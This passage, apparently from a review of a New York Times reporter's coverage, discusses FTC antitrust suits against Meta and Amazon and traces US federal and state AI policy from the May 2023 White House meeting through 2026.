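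Three years later, Meta stopped producing new content for Supernatural as it cut back on virtual reality. Critics of the suit can point out that Meta never came to dominate an important new market, but the purchase also did little for Supernatural's users in the long run.

Khan's critics thought suits like these wasted the agency's resources and discouraged useful acquisitions. Investors back startups partly because they hope a bigger company will buy them. *U.S. to Probe AI Monopoly Concerns* argued that enforcement in the US and Europe had become too aggressive, and that opposition to Adobe's attempt to buy the design company Figma had discouraged other deals. The Figma deal is a weak example to use against Khan, because the decisive opposition came from European and British regulators. Figma also went public in 2025 and was worth more than twice Adobe's offer on its first day of trading,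 though its shares later fell sharply.

The strategy had some success. Nvidia dropped its bid to buy the chip designer Arm in 2022 after regulators in several countries objected and the FTC sued. The deal would have given Nvidia ownership of designs that many of its competitors rely on. Court rulings don't include results like this, or any deals that companies never proposed because they expected a legal challenge.

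### Meta, Instagram and WhatsApp

The FTC's bigger case against Meta came years after the purchases it challenged. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. The FTC reviewed both purchases at the time and allowed them. It did not sue until December 2020, and the trial began in April 2025.

The FTC argued that Meta had bought the two companies because they threatened its monopoly in personal social networking. Its best evidence was messages that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had written before the purchases. In a 2008 email he wrote that "it is better to buy than compete", and in 2012 he agreed with his finance chief that neutralizing a potential competitor was one reason to buy Instagram. The FTC wanted Meta to sell both apps.

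Meta argued that it had turned Instagram and WhatsApp from small companies into much better services, and that it competed for people's attention with TikTok and YouTube, which the FTC had left out of its definition of the market. Prowly credits McCabe with an article on this defense, "Here's What Meta Argued to Fend Off Monopoly Claims in Landmark Trial". According to the article's summary, Meta called only a handful of witnesses as it tried to prove that it had helped the two apps. McCabe is also credited with a guide to the Trump administration's tech antitrust cases, published the week the trial began.

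On November 18, 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The emails were evidence of what Zuckerberg intended more than a decade earlier, not of whether Meta was still a monopolist. Boasberg found that posts from friends took up only 17 percent of Americans' time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram. They mostly watched videos, often from strangers, much as they would on TikTok. When one of the apps was unavailable, many users moved to the others, which is good evidence that they compete. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

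Both supporters and opponents of early intervention can use this result. The supporters include Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, whom McCabe had interviewed about net neutrality years earlier. They argue in *Too little, too late* that after-the-fact enforcement can't keep pace with technology markets. CCIA, a tech industry trade group, noted in *Two Rulings, One Lesson* (2026) that ChatGPT didn't exist when the government sued Google, and concluded that innovation is making many sectors highly dynamic.

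CCIA's argument is better at explaining why Meta won than at showing that the purchases did no harm. TikTok's later success doesn't show how an independent Instagram would have competed with Facebook before TikTok arrived. The FTC might have had a stronger case about the market in 2012, but it would have had to predict what Instagram would become, and a court might have rejected that prediction, as one later rejected a similar prediction about Within.

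### Amazon

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon on September 26, 2023, six years after Khan's student article on the company. Their claims were more conventional than the article's. They accused Amazon of keeping prices high, whereas Khan had worried in the article that it could use low prices to build up dangerous power.

The FTC says that Amazon punishes independent sellers, who account for most of the items sold on its site, by making their products hard to find if they offer lower prices on other websites. Under the agency's theory, a rival store that charges sellers lower fees can't attract shoppers with lower prices, because sellers don't dare to offer them. The FTC also says that sellers effectively have to use Amazon's warehouses and delivery service to qualify for Prime, its subscription program, which makes it costlier for them to sell elsewhere. According to the complaint, Amazon's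 fees take close to half of a typical seller's revenue.

Amazon answers that it competes with all of retail, including physical stores, not just the few "online superstores" in the FTC's market definition. It says it has no duty to promote a bad price, and that forcing it to do so would raise prices and slow deliveries. As in the Meta case, much depends on whether the judge accepts the government's narrow definition of the market.

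The FTC's evidence against Amazon includes a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie. The FTC says Amazon used it to find products whose prices other stores would raise if Amazon raised them first, and that the algorithm brought in more than $1 billion in extra profit. Amazon says the tool was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it scrapped the project years ago. If the FTC is right, Nessie is evidence that competitors weren't keeping Amazon's prices in check, but it doesn't by itself show that Amazon excluded any of them.

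In 2024 Judge John Chun dismissed some of the states' claims but let the core of the case go ahead. Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement with the FTC in September 2025 didn't affect this case, because it settled a consumer protection case about how the company signed people up for Prime and made it hard to cancel.

McCabe is not confirmed as an author or co-author of any article devoted to the Amazon suit. The June 2024 scoop mentions the suit only as one of the four that followed the 2019 agreement. Chun has scheduled the trial for February 2027 in Seattle and will decide the case without a jury.

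## AI policy in the White House and Congress

McCabe's only confirmed byline on AI rules is an article about a White House meeting in May 2023, under President Biden. None has yet been confirmed from President Trump's second term. McCabe may well have written others, but colleagues, especially Cecilia Kang, led much of the Times's coverage of AI policy.

### The May 2023 meeting

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met for more than an hour with the leaders of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. President Biden joined briefly. It was the first time the White House had gathered the major AI chief executives since ChatGPT came out. In *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*, McCabe called the meeting the administration's most visible effort to respond to calls for regulation. The Spokesman-Review of Spokane, Washington, reprinted the article under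 McCabe's byline.

The officials wanted to put pressure on the companies. Harris said in a statement that companies had an "ethical, moral and legal responsibility" to make their products safe, and that they had to obey existing laws. The invitation, which the Times obtained, promised a frank discussion of the risks. The White House (2023) listed ten officials as participants, including the commerce secretary and the national security adviser. Four companies attended, linked in pairs by investments that the FTC began studying eight months later.

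The administration also announced that day that the National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on new AI research centers and that the White House would publish draft guidelines for federal agencies' own use of AI. Several companies had agreed to let outsiders probe their products at a cybersecurity conference in August. None of this limited what the companies could build or sell. The conference went ahead as planned. The guidelines became final in March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced them a year later.

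McCabe's article is about AI safety, but it also discusses market power at some length. It quotes a guest essay from the previous day's Times by Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC. Khan compared the moment to the rise of Google and Facebook and warned that AI could entrench the biggest tech companies if the government didn't regulate it properly. McCabe also went back to Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator he had interviewed at Axios. Wheeler argued that Europe and China were already writing rules and that there is "a first mover advantage in policy" as well as in business.

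The reprint quotes only current and former Democratic officials. No executive responds to Harris, and nobody makes the case for waiting, which in 2023 was mainly that lawmakers didn't yet know which risks would matter. Newspapers often trim the articles they reprint, so the original may have been more balanced. The reprint does mention critics' fears about discrimination, lost jobs and disinformation. It also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who wanted to speak freely about the technology's dangers, resigned from Google that week.

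McCabe's one prediction was that law enforcement agencies might take the first concrete steps to rein in AI. Several agencies had pledged in April to punish violations of existing law that involved automated systems. The prediction was about half right. The FTC opened a consumer protection investigation of OpenAI that July, but the most important federal action of the year came from the White House.

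### Articles with unconfirmed bylines

Three weeks after the meeting, the Times reported that Microsoft was calling for AI rules. The Benton Institute's news digest entry, *Microsoft Calls for AI Rules to Minimize the Technology’s Risks* (2023), gives the headline but no author, so McCabe could have written the article.

CNN (2023) reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted a new federal regulator to license the development of the most advanced AI, along with safety standards and mandatory disclosures. OpenAI had made a similar proposal the week before. IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. In its blueprint, Microsoft also asked the government to build on an existing federal framework for managing AI risks and to require "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure.

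A license requirement could make AI safer, but it could also protect Microsoft and OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing and an independent oversight office in a bipartisan framework, which Congress didn't enact. By July 2026, Smith had a different complaint, telling Fortune that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nusca, 2026, *The problem with US AI policy*).

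The byline on the Times's main article about Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, is also unconfirmed. The order went further than anything announced in May. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. But a president can revoke an executive order, and Trump revoked this one within hours of taking office in January 2025.

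The same uncertainty applies to the Senate's AI road map, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators from both parties released on May 15, 2024. It recommended heavy federal spending on AI research and left most of the regulation to Senate committees. Tech companies liked its light approach to regulation, but civil society groups complained that it lacked detail on how to keep AI from marginalizing people, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) recorded praise from IBM's chief executive, which isn't surprising, since the road map didn't propose the agency that IBM had opposed.

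Even the more popular ideas had trouble in Congress. A bipartisan 2024 bill to support AI testing and research had broad industry backing and passed committee, but its sponsors failed to attach it to the annual defense bill. They were trying again two years later, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

### Where colleagues led

Kang wrote the Times's report on the first of the forums that led to the road map. In September 2023 Schumer brought 22 guests, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, to a closed session with dozens of senators. Most of the executives agreed that AI needed regulation, but Kang reported a disagreement over open-source AI, which outsiders can download and modify. Zuckerberg said open sourcing spread the technology's benefits, while Bill Gates and Jack Clark of Anthropic raised security concerns.

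Kang also wrote the report on the White House's March 2026 framework, a set of recommendations for a national AI law. Sheera Frenkel and Tripp Mickle covered Trump's June 2026 order on reviewing AI models. They had earlier reported, with Julian E. Barnes and Dustin Volz, that the order was under discussion. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quoted that report and called the plan a revival of a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had once mocked.

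McCabe's name is not among the confirmed bylines from the Trump years, but this is weak evidence about what he was covering. None of the 11 headlines that Prowly lists from around spring 2025 is about AI rules, but the Google and Meta cases were both in court then. In the table, "unconfirmed" means the author could be McCabe, a colleague or several reporters together.

| Date | Federal step | Byline on the Times's main article |
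|---|---|---|
| May 4, 2023 | White House pressed four AI companies to limit risks | David McCabe |
| July and September 2023 | Fifteen companies, in two groups, accepted voluntary safety standards | Unconfirmed |
| September 13, 2023 | Schumer held the first Senate AI forum | Cecilia Kang |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden's order required safety reporting on the most powerful models | Unconfirmed |
| May 15, 2024 | Senate road map recommended research spending and left most rules to committees | Unconfirmed |
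| January 20 and 23, 2025 | Trump revoked Biden's order, then ordered a plan to promote AI | Unconfirmed |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump directed agencies to challenge some state AI laws | Unconfirmed |
| March 20, 2026 | White House framework asked Congress for a national AI law | Cecilia Kang |
| June 2026 | Trump signed an order on reviewing AI models | Sheera Frenkel and Tripp Mickle |
| September 29, 2026 | AI companies and Trump signed a voluntary accord | Unconfirmed |

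The June order upset an industry that had expected Trump to leave it alone. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but still hadn't published it in September. The delay supports Smith's complaint about transparency.

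The September accord provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). This is close to Biden's voluntary standards, which already included third-party security testing by September 2023. Trump's administration may find it harder to agree on anything stricter because, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), its new "super intelligence" task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

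### The fight over state laws

Trump's December 2025 order targeted the AI laws that states had been passing while Congress debated. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and the threat of withholding some federal funds. It exempts state laws on child safety, data center zoning and the states' own purchases of AI. The Next Web (2026) reported that the Commerce Department singled out laws in Colorado, California and New York for scrutiny in March, and that any court cases would probably take two to three years.

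Only Congress could settle the matter quickly, by preempting state law, which means overriding it with federal law. Supporters of a single national rule argue that differing state requirements will hold back innovation. Opponents answer that AI is changing too fast for anyone to know the right rule yet, so states should be free to experiment, and that states already regulate many of the fields where people use AI, such as policing and education. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sets out both positions. Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a joint letter whose authors include legislators from seven states, cite deepfakes, job losses and the exploitation of workers and consumers as reasons for concern. The argument for uniformity would be stronger if a federal standard existed to replace the state laws. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption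 and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, the pause that Republicans proposed in 2025 would have displaced most targeted state AI laws without putting anything in their place. The Senate voted 99-1 to remove the pause from a budget bill.

The idea of preempting state AI laws returned in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) quotes Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, calling it "an incredibly broad preemption regime". Fortune (2026) reported that six months after Trump signed his order, states were regulating AI more than before, while Congress had stalled.
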